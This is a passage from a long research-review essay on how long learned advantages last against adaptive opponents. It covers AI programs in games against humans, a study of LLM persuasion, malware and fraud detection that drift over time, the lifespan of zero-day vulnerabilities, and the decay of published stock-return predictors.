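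In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs called warriors, which run in the same simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction at a time. The computer's memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including cells that hold an opponent's code. Some instructions end the process that executes them, and a warrior with no processes left is out of the game. Some warriors scatter these instructions through memory, while others copy themselves to many places or search for the enemy before attacking.

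A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and revised them. The search for better ones worked as follows:

1. Sort the existing warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keep the best of each kind.
2. Pick one of these at random and have the language model change its code.
3. Run the new version in battle. The survivors share a fixed reward at every moment, so a warrior gains both by lasting longer and by eliminating others.
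4. Keep the new version if it does better than the current best of its kind, and repeat.

In the first test, Kumar and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of this search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 283 (96.3%). Programs that the language model wrote without this search beat only 1.7% on average.

But the figure of 283 counts every human program that at least one specialist beat or tied with, and every human program had a specialist evolved against it. A single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs on average. A pool of copies could store all the specialists, but it would still have to decide which one to use. It would avoid losing to 96.3% of these opponents if it always chose the best one, but only 27.9% on average if it chose at random. An opponent could also switch programs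 after the pool had chosen.

In the second test, the set of opponents grew each round. Each of 96 runs started from a different human-written program. In the first round, the search looked for a warrior that could beat this program, and in every later round the new warrior had to fight all the earlier ones at once. The earlier warriors never changed. Kumar and colleagues then matched the winner of each round against 317 human-written programs, one at a time, and counted how many it beat or tied.

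That share rose over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues show the rise in a graph but do not give a single figure for its size. One of their warriors beat 80.1% of the human programs and beat or tied with 84.5%, but they chose it as an example of strong performance, so it isn't typical.

The share also rose when each new warrior faced only the previous round's winner. Training with even a short memory therefore taught fairly general lessons, as long as the opponent kept changing. Training against up to ten predecessors instead of one had a clearer effect on rock-paper-scissors cycles, reducing their number by 77%.

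Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human-written programs, although their code remained as different as before. Those that started many processes tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop all of them. This tactic is closer to general skill than to a counter-strategy. The convergence in performance was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by averaging over many runs.

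But as the history grows, the search responds less to the newest opponent, because each new warrior makes up a smaller share of the opposition. Variety within the search also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall instead of the best of each kind, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

The human-written programs could not adapt, so the results measure how well the warriors performed against a range of existing styles, but not how long their advantage would last if human programmers studied them and wrote programs to counter them. Kumar and colleagues propose experiments in which many programs evolve at the same time, which would come closer to a real contest.

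### Exploiters, past selves and plain self-play

AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a more elaborate pool called a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) lists the league's three kinds of member as main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents were meant to become strong players. Main exploiters searched for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters did the same for the league as a whole. The main agents then trained against what the exploiters had found.

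An exploiter can be useful even if it is a poor player in general, like the Go attacker that amateurs could beat. The league supplied adaptive opponents before the program played any real ones, but it could prepare the main agents only for weaknesses that the exploiters found.

OpenAI used a simpler mixture to train OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The developers also varied which characters played and which items they bought, to prepare the program for the wide variety of strategies that people use.

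Dota 2's publisher regularly changes the game's rules and the characters' abilities. Retraining from scratch each time was impractical, so OpenAI's engineers developed ways to transfer the trained network to a new version of the game or of their own software. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, once eight days before a match against the world champions. Berner and colleagues report that training continued without a loss of performance. Most of what the program had learned therefore survived the changes, though the publisher was not making them to defeat it.

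Straka and colleagues asked whether a pool of past opponents is necessary. They trained a program to play Generals.io, a game in which each player's army grows as it takes territory on a grid. Players see only the area around their own cells and win by capturing the enemy's general. The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against the current version of itself. It became the strongest player on the game's public one-on-one ladder.

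The deployed network did still draw on earlier versions, because the researchers used a running average of the weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training instead of the newest weights. They think the average may retain behaviour that works against opponents the newest version no longer meets. Once training was well under way, the averaged network was stronger than the newest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games between them. Late in training the difference was 32 points, or about 55% of games.

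The Generals.io result shows that a program can beat the best human players without training on past opponents. Straka and colleagues did not train an attacker against their program, so it is unclear how hard it is to exploit. Its wins against humans are not enough to show that it is, because KataGo was also far stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues trained a program to defeat it.

### Poker professionals and a program that repaired itself

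Strong human players, unlike stored programs, can think about why they lost. Communications of the ACM describes two long poker contests between professionals and programs from Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals won the first, a 13-day contest against a program called Claudico. Its developers, Tuomas Sandholm and his students, abandoned it and wrote a new one, Libratus.

In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against Libratus over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. Two of them had also played Claudico. All four had far more time to look for weaknesses than a player gets in a normal match.

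Libratus had three parts. The first calculated an overall strategy before the match, the second worked out a more detailed plan for the situations that came up, and the third repaired weaknesses that opponents had found in the overall strategy. Carnegie Mellon University states that the program made these repairs during the competition, based on its opponents' play.

The professionals' search for weaknesses therefore also showed where Libratus needed to improve. A weakness that one of them found could lead to a repair that helped against all four. Of these contests, this one comes closest to pooled learning against opponents who were learning at the same time.

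Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final margin as $1,766,250 in chips, or about $14.72 a hand.

The improvements Libratus learned were harder for opponents to undermine than a counter-strategy. Once a program has fixed a weak reply to an unusual bet, opponents can stop making that bet, but the fix doesn't then make the program easier to beat.

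It is unclear from the match how much the repairs contributed, because no version of Libratus without them played the same professionals. The two other parts might have been enough to win. Comparing Libratus's victory with Claudico's earlier defeat does not help either, because the developers had replaced the whole program.

### OpenAI Five in public

Dota 2 players had shown early on that they could find weaknesses in a very strong program. In 2017, OpenAI had a program that played a one-on-one version of the game, and at least one top professional called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at a tournament and let visitors try to beat it by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports that they played more than 1,000 games and that their successful tricks were of three kinds:

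- A player could lure the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map, so that the program's tower eventually fell.
- An unusual pair of items made a player fast enough to get an early kill.
- Some very skilled players could win the first fight with a well-aimed attack.

The first two would probably have been easy to copy once somebody had described them.

According to OpenAI (2019), the later five-a-side program, OpenAI Five, had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live matches against them, as had AlphaStar. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 characters, so the program did not have to master the whole game.

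A two-game match gives opponents almost no time to adapt. OpenAI therefore let anyone on the internet play against the program from 18 to 21 April, partly to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The program won 99.4% of the games and lost 42, to 29 teams.

The program's headline win rate is slightly inflated because it includes 3,140 wins in games that its human opponents abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, still a 99.0% win rate.

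The average team played only about 2.3 games, so most had little chance to learn. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came after 459 games, so people did need practice, or at least many attempts. It also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If those teams had 42 wins between them, they played about 175 games, or six each, which is more than most teams played. This fits the idea that they learned from experience, but better teams may also have been more eager to keep playing.

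ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that one team won ten games in a row by "split-pushing", attacking in several parts of the map at once to draw the defenders apart. At the program's overall loss rate, ten wins in a row would be almost impossible by luck. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that three other teams won three games in a row. That count doesn't quite agree with Berner and colleagues. If 29 teams shared 42 wins and one team took ten, at most two others could have won three or more.

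The ten wins matter more for pooled learning than their share of the total suggests, because a method that beat one copy was likely to work against the others, as with KataGo. If the Arena had lasted for months, more teams might have learned to split-push, and OpenAI might have trained the program to resist it. The players may not all have faced the same version during the few days the Arena was open, because the program's training run did not end until 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

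### Three weeks against a fixed Stratego program

In a 2025 match, one very strong player had more time and clearer information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. They matched it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history.

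They played 20 games over three weeks, with time between games for Niemeijer to prepare. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he knew he could exploit any weakness repeatedly. They paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The series has too few losses to show whether Niemeijer was improving. Twenty games are also too few to learn much about a program that randomises. Ataraxos picks a new arrangement of its pieces at random for each game, and it surrounds its flag with bombs about two-thirds of the time. An opponent would need to see roughly 80 arrangements to distinguish that rate from one-half by three standard deviations.

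Sokota and colleagues had to prevent the program from becoming predictable during training. When they reduced its randomness too quickly, it improved fast at first, but then had little capacity to learn more and was often easy to exploit.

They also found that Ataraxos could become weaker against other opponents by adapting to its own play. Before each move, the program simulates how the game might continue, with its own network playing both sides. A penalty normally keeps its choice close to the one the network would have made without the simulations. The simulations raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218 with the penalty but lowered it to 1,733 without it, because the program had adjusted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

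The same team's results in Barrage Stratego, a faster form of the game with eight pieces a side, give a little more evidence about the effect of experience. A version of the program without simulations played 50 games against each of three of the world's four top-ranked players and won all three series. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws for the program. He then played another 50 games against a version that used simulations. Both versions chose their starting positions in the same way and played in a similar style, so he had already learned a good deal about his opponent. The program still did better than before, with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws. The simulations therefore helped the program more than his experience helped him, but we can't tell from this result how much his experience helped.

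In an earlier test, DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. Sokota and colleagues add that most strong players had left the site by then. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. The stronger field may explain the drop in its win rate better than adaptation does.

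### Two months on a public ladder

The Generals.io program met adaptable opponents for longer than Ataraxos did. Straka and colleagues ran it on the public ladder for two months without updating it. The site publishes a record of every game, so opponents could study its play. The program won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and 69.6% of those against the highest-rated group of human players. It finished first in all ten weekly standings, although its lead varied widely.

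Two players shared the highest rating that any human reached on the ladder during this period. The program beat one of them 189 games to 67 and the other 32 to 18, including a few games played after the two months had ended. The first player's 256 games are the most that one person played against an unchanging program in any of these contests. A player who had found a reliable way to win should have closed more of the gap over that many games, but this one could still have improved somewhat towards the end without the totals showing it.

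The ratings are weak evidence that the program had not lost its advantage by then. Straka and colleagues recalculated them with different weights on recent results. Even the version that reflects only about the last ten games put the program first, 156 Elo points ahead of the next player. This rating is imprecise because it is based on so few games, and they estimate a 25% chance that another player was rated at least as high.

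### People who learn to discount a persuader

Persuasion differs from these games because the person being persuaded can stop listening. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied this with an online quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The partner was either another person, who earned money for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not help.

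Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The difference was small when the persuader argued for the correct answer (88.6% vs. 85.1%) and larger when it argued for the wrong one (45.7% vs. 35.4%).

Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, to about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less effective. Liu and colleagues found a similar decline in a second study with another model, DeepSeek v3, which started about seven points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so that it had no lead by the end. The second study had no human persuaders of its own, so this comparison uses those from the first and is less reliable.

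The decline came mainly from questions where the models argued for the wrong answer. On those, participants' agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question. When Claude argued for the correct answer, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The experience that seems to have mattered most was remaining at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Participants who had this experience followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time afterward, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

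Participants apparently learned that the source was unreliable, a broader lesson than how to answer one argument. They may also have noticed its style. When Liu and colleagues used a later version of Claude to count repetitive features in the conversations, it found far more in the language models' messages than in people's. If participants were reacting to that style, a persuader could win some of them back by changing it, but new wording would help less if they had stopped trusting the advice itself.

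Neither model learned from its failures, so the study doesn't show whether pooling and comparing thousands of these conversations would have preserved the lead. Liu and colleagues also looked for the decline only after the main analysis, and only over a single session of ten questions, so it may not continue at the same rate. The starting advantage also varies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models persuade as well as or better than humans in some studies and worse in others, largely depending on the context.

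### How the contests compare

| Contest | Who could adapt | For how long | Was the system updated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, poker, 2017 | Four professionals | 20 days, 120,000 hands | Yes, it repaired weaknesses during the match | Program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| OpenAI Five Arena, Dota 2, 2019 | 3,193 teams | Four days, about 2.3 games per team | Unclear | Program won 99.4% of games, but one team won ten in a row |
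| Ataraxos, Stratego, 2025 | One world champion | Three weeks, 20 games | No | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss for the program |
| Ataraxos, Barrage Stratego | The same champion | Two series of 50 games | Simulations added between series | Program won 26–21 with 3 draws, then 31–14 with 5 draws |
| Generals.io ladder, 2026 | All players on the ladder | Two months | No | Program won 82.5% of 1,147 games |
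| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, persuasion | 354 quiz takers | Ten questions | No | Lead over human persuaders fell from about 13 points to about 4 |

In the games, the programs stayed ahead throughout the contests, even when they could not learn and their opponents could. The one clear exception in the table is the team that won ten games in a row against the Dota 2 program. The programs had learned mostly from self-play, not from records of their opponents' habits, so little of what they had learned would become obsolete if those opponents changed how they played. Persuasion is the only case with a measured decline, and it took the least time. Participants could protect themselves by ignoring Claude's argument, without having to find a better one.

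Human adaptation is also a weaker test than the one KataGo faced. KataGo's attackers could practise on a private copy of it, while Niemeijer had 20 games in which to adapt. A policy that holds up against a champion for three weeks might still lose to a program trained to beat it.

The sample is only four game-playing programs and one study of persuasion. Five people did all the adapting in the main poker and Stratego matches. Developers are also more likely to publicise matches their programs win, although Claudico's defeat became public too. Libratus is the only system in the table known to have learned from its opponents while they learned from it. None of these contests tested programs with and without pooled experience against the same opponents, so they cannot show how much pooling added.

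## Shared defences against malware, fraud and software attacks

Security companies have pooled data for years against opponents who profit from evading them. They collect suspicious programs from many customers, identify the malicious ones, train a detector on them and send it to everyone, so an attack on one customer helps protect the rest. When a detector works, the people who write malware (malicious software) lose money, so they change their programs. The detector then misses more of them, and the companies have to collect the new versions and retrain it.

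Malware also changes for other reasons. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, draw on earlier research to distinguish deliberate disguise from bug fixes, new features and changes in programmers' tools. The studies below do not separate these causes, so the decay they measure is only partly due to attackers adapting.

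### Why early tests overstated detection

Academic papers once reported nearly perfect malware detection, partly because researchers trained their detectors on some software that was newer than the software used to test them. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested two published detectors in *TESSERACT*, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They scored each detector by its F1, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

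Most researchers divided apps at random into training and test sets, and two malware detectors tested this way scored 0.91 and 0.83. When the same detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random division makes the task easier because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and nearly every family ends up with some members in the training set. In real use, a detector meets families that didn't exist when it was trained.

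An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when the test apps came from later years. But a program that labelled every app malicious would score about 0.95 on that test set.

Retraining helps, but an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), finds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

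### Retraining on a schedule or after a change

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, ran 400 experiments to find out how often a classifier needs retraining. They took 23,190 malicious Android programs from five families, dated between 2005 and 2020, and sorted each family by date into batches of 50. The task was to distinguish one family, as it changed over time, from a fixed sample of another.

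They tried four types of classifier on all 20 ordered pairs of families. In 80 experiments they never retrained the classifier, and in another 80 they retrained it on every batch. In the remaining 240 they retrained it only when one of three tests detected drift. The boundary test, one of the three, draws a boundary around most of the programs in a batch and counts how many programs in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of programs outside the boundary to programs inside it changes by more than a set amount, the test signals that the classifier needs retraining.

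The table gives average results for a neural network, the most accurate classifier when they retrained on every batch.

| When they retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| On every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When the boundary test detected drift | 94.9% | About 65% |
| When a clustering test detected drift | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When a statistical comparison of batches detected drift | 93.8% | About 69% |

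Berruz Chungata and colleagues report the savings as percentages, not as numbers of retrainings. For a family with 100 batches, a 65% saving would mean about 35 retrainings instead of 99.

Every model trained on 60 programs, 30 from each family, so the 14-percentage-point gap between never retraining and always retraining comes from the age of the data, not the amount. The older model probably declined more steeply than the averages suggest, because half of the programs in every test were the same 20 early members of the comparison family. If the model classified all of those correctly, it classified only 65% of the programs from the changing family correctly.

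These accuracy figures are higher than we should expect from a working system. The researchers adjusted each model using the same programs they then tested it on, and they call the result an upper bound on performance. They also chose the settings for the drift tests while looking at the results. The models were tested on telling one malware family from another, whereas a customer needs to tell malware from clean software.

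Unlike the drift tests, retraining needs labels, and Kalný and colleagues point out that correct ones often arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues relied on a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus products, and they cite research that these verdicts take about a year to settle. A defender would therefore have to either wait and train on old malware or retrain immediately with more mistakes in its labels.

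### Fingerprints, file features and behaviour

Some descriptions of an attack stay useful much longer than others. A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from its entire contents. Changing even one character of the file produces an unrelated code. A shared list of fingerprints is therefore quick to check and raises almost no false alarms, but an entry is useless against the next version of the same program. Microsoft blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to company figures cited in *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

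A detector can instead learn static features of a file, such as its size and the functions it calls. A new version of the malware usually keeps enough of these for the detector to recognise it, at least for a while. Behaviour is harder to change, because a program that steals data has to find the data and send it somewhere, whatever its file looks like. If a rule detects how it does this, the malware's author must find another way that works.

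Saul and colleagues tested this difference on about 50,000 malicious and 41,000 clean Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. For each program they obtained a report of what it did in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. They built a system called Trident in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the first month and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour.
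2. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that passed several checks, including that they raised no alarm on any of 7,006 clean programs.
3. For each new program, Trident combined the verdicts of a conventional detector that used static features, the rules, and the language model's own reading of the report.

The conventional detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, while Trident's started and ended at 0.975. The table shows averages over the whole test period.

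| Detector | F1 | False alarms per 10,000 clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.966 | 10 |
| Static features, retrained monthly | 0.978 | 8 |
| Neurlux, a neural network that learns from behaviour reports | 0.957 | 97 |
| Behaviour rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases | 0.966 | 24 |
| Trident | 0.982 | 3 |

Most of the decline came from new versions of familiar malware. In the last month, the conventional detector missed 27% of malware from families absent from its training data and 15% from families it had trained on. But the new families made up only about 15% of that month's malware, so roughly three-quarters of the programs it missed came from families it had already seen. Saul and colleagues attribute the rules' stability to better performance on new families, but their monthly figures suggest that, by the end, most of the rules' advantage came from continuing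 to recognise familiar families.

Behavioural data alone did not prevent decay. Neurlux also used behaviour reports, and it slightly outperformed the rules for the first six months but then fell behind. Saul and colleagues suspect that conventional methods learn coincidences. In one earlier collection of reports, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples, all of them malicious. A conventional classifier would treat the name as a warning sign, while a language model can draw on general knowledge to recognise it as a music service.

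That general knowledge may also have given Gemini an unfair advantage in the test, because its training data run to January 2025 and may include information about malware from 2020. Pendlebury and colleagues warned against this kind of advantage. To check for it, Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing with malware first seen in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 other programs from that year, compared with 94.2% for the rules in the original test. Memorised examples are therefore unlikely to explain how well the rules detect malware. The check does not show how well the rules work over time, because it did not track the new rules through later months.

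People writing malware in 2019 and 2020 were not responding to Trident. If many companies used it, malware writers would have a reason to change the behaviour that its rules describe. This would probably take them longer than changing a file, but the experiment does not show how much longer. Trident is also slower to run than a list of fingerprints, since a sandbox can take five minutes or more per program, and the rules often fail when a program crashes or does very little in the sandbox.

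### What sharing adds to fresh data

For the monthly retraining in the Trident experiment, Saul and colleagues added a random 1% of the previous month's programs, only about 66 on average, to an original training set of more than 11,000. This raised the conventional detector's average F1 from 0.966 to 0.978. If a few dozen recent examples can do this, a defender may not need a pool to get enough data. It may still need one for variety, because the added programs came from a collection that already covered many sources, and a single company might not see the same range.

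Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, compared shared and separate learning more directly. It worked with 13 financial institutions on a model for detecting unusual transactions. The institutions used federated learning, so none had to share customer records. By Swift's account, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

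This is the company's own claim, and the ten million transactions were artificial. Swift's announcement does not give the detection rates behind the comparison or the number of false alarms. The trial tested only known frauds, in what Swift describes as a test environment, so no fraudster could respond. It supports the idea that a wider view helps to recognise existing patterns, but does not show how long the advantage would last. In September 2025, Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

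Researchers would need to compare at least four detectors to separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of fresh data: one trained on a single bank's old data, one on that bank's recent data, one on the pool's old data and one on the pool's recent data. Berruz Chungata and colleagues changed the age of the data but not the amount, while Swift compared a pool with a single institution. Neither tested whether a pool's advantage grows or shrinks as its data age.

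Fraudsters can also respond by choosing another victim. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), a conference abstract, asserts that criminals in the UK move to less secure providers when one bank strengthens its defences. It describes a syndicate through which the company Jaywing had major banks share data on fraudulent applications from 2004. If fraud moves like this, a bank's own results overstate the benefit to all customers, because some of the losses it avoids fall on other banks. A pool could warn the likely next victims, but institutions outside it might then attract more fraud.

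Security companies and their customers also exchange threat feeds, which are lists of file fingerprints, internet addresses and other traces of known attacks. An entry helps a subscriber only if it arrives before the same trace appears at that subscriber's site. A feed's value therefore depends on how much the attacks on its members overlap and how long warnings take to arrive.

Suppose the same malicious file reaches 100 sites at random times over 24 hours, and a warning takes six hours to travel from the first victim to the others. The warning would arrive in time for about 74 sites. With 1,000 sites it would protect about 749, almost the same proportion, because extra members do little to shorten the delay. If the attack were spread over a month, the warning would protect about 98 of the 100 sites, but it would protect none if the attack ended within six hours. If every site received a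 different file, sharing fingerprints would help nobody, although sharing a rule based on the files' common behaviour still could.

These figures are calculated, and none of the studies above measured overlap or delay in live feeds. Still, the figures show why the type of lesson matters as much as the size of the pool. A six-hour delay can take up all the time a fingerprint is useful, but would hardly matter for a rule about behaviour that stays useful for a year.

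### How long undisclosed software flaws stay useful

What attackers learn can also lose its value. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that has not become public, so users have no patch for it. Whoever finds one can keep it secret, and its value may last until somebody else finds and reports it or the software's maker happens to remove it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reports RAND Corporation research on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The exploits came from a private research group and dated from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a quarter lasting less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.53. These figures are statistical estimates, because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group held.

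These lessons probably lasted so long because defenders didn't know anyone had learned them. A malware author sees sales or infections fall when a detector works, whereas the maker of a flawed program may see no sign that attackers have found the flaw. A flaw would be harder to keep secret if thousands of copies used it, because each use gives defenders another chance to notice.

A defender can sometimes make such a lesson worthless without discovering it. Ablon reports that general protections introduced around 2007 changed which type of memory error the group's exploits relied on. Such protections act on a whole class of flaws, including some known only to attackers.

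The 6.9-year average comes from one group's collection, and Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about rival governments that find the same flaw and also keep it secret. In a separate report, RAND estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million, partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last.

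Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They see this as a sign that the number is stabilising. The count includes only detected cases, so it cannot show how many flaws remain secret. It also does not measure how long the flaws survive.

Other companies report the time to exploit, the average interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first attack that uses it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant during 2025, estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. The Zero Day Clock project measures from public disclosure, and its average fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours by 23 July 2026 (IT Brief, 2026).

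These falling numbers are evidence that defenders who wait for a public warning are often too late. They are weaker evidence that secret flaws now have shorter lives, because longer secret use would also lower the average. For example, a flaw that attackers used for two years before its disclosure would count as about minus 730 days.

Artificial intelligence could shorten the time that software flaws stay secret by helping defenders find them. Forescout, a security company, says its AI-assisted search found four previously unknown flaws in one product, including one its researchers had missed when they examined the product by hand. It also reports that all the models in its latest tests could complete basic vulnerability research, whereas 55% had failed a year earlier. These tests, which the company ran itself, show that rediscovery is becoming easier but do not measure how often it happens.

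If AI-assisted searching doubled the rate at which flaws come to light, the average life in RAND's data would halve to about three and a half years, still much longer than a fingerprint stays useful. The same tools could also help attackers replace the flaws they lose, since they keep their skill at finding flaws after one is patched. The 2025 and 2026 figures do not show which effect is larger.

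Attackers can still use a flaw after it is discovered, until users receive and install a patch. RAND found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Faster discovery would therefore protect phone users much sooner than factories or power stations, unless suppliers of industrial systems also began to issue updates more often.

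## Lessons that aged in markets, firms and wars

An undisclosed software flaw can stay useful for years because few people know about it. In finance, researchers can measure what happens when a profitable lesson becomes public, because academic journals date their issues and share price records go back decades.

### Published predictors of share returns

Financial economists have found many traits that predicted which shares would do better than others, such as a low price relative to the company's assets or a strong rise over recent months. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.)

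They compared each portfolio's returns in three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of that study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, and the time after publication. Their own data ended in 2013 and covered an average of 13 years after publication.

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | – |
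| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The percentages in the last column come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages.

Luck and trading could each cause such a fall. A researcher who tries enough traits will find some that worked only by luck, and these should stop working as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone reads the paper. Traders can also learn of a real pattern and buy the underpriced shares until little profit is left. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that luck can explain, because some traders probably heard about the research early. They therefore attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to trading after publication.

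The timing suggests that luck explains less than the full 26%. Returns hardly fell in the first 12 months after the original data ended, whereas any part due to luck should have disappeared at once. From then until two years after publication, monthly returns were more than 0.2 percentage points below their original level. The shortfall grew to 0.41 points in the third year after publication and 0.43 in the fourth, then shrank to 0.21 in the fifth. McLean and Pontiff warn that splitting the data this finely makes the estimates less reliable, and the large change between the fourth and fifth years supports their warning. If the pattern is real, most of the response to publication took more than two years to appear.

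Other changes after publication also suggest that traders were acting on the predictors. People traded more of the shares in these portfolios, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares predicted to do poorly. The portfolios also began to move more closely with those based on other published predictors, as they would if the same investors were using all of them. Returns fell less where trading was expensive or risky, for example in small companies whose shares seldom change hands. How much value a lesson keeps therefore depends partly on how expensive or risky it is for other people to act on it.

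Some predictors of returns can keep working after investors learn about them. If some shares earn more because they are riskier, investors who learn this have no reason to bid up the price until the extra return disappears. McLean and Pontiff also cite a follow-up study in which the returns from momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, rose after publication. Averaged across predictors, returns shrank after publication but did not vanish.

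Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns even if nobody had read the journals. McLean and Pontiff allowed for this by removing everything that affected all the predictors in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53%. But their design has no control group. A pattern found by mechanically searching the same data but never published might have faded just as much, in which case publication would not be the cause.

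*Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the differences in how far predictors' risk-adjusted returns fell, and that the fall for newly published predictors grew by five percentage points every year. Traders may have become quicker to use new research, but researchers may also have tried more combinations before finding something to publish. The other variables that best predicted the fall were signs of this kind of overfitting.

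Publication shares a lesson with everyone, including competitors, so these results probably overstate how fast a private pool's lessons would lose value. Secrecy would give only limited protection, because a large pool can use up a lesson without any opponent learning it. If a million copies traded on one private signal, their own orders would push prices towards the level at which the signal was no longer profitable.

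### Trading signals from language models

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested a signal that many investors could obtain at about the same time. They had GPT-4 read news headlines about 4,123 American companies and rate each one as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised what happened next. Prices kept drifting in the direction of GPT-4's rating for a day or two. Buying on good overnight news and selling short on bad earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

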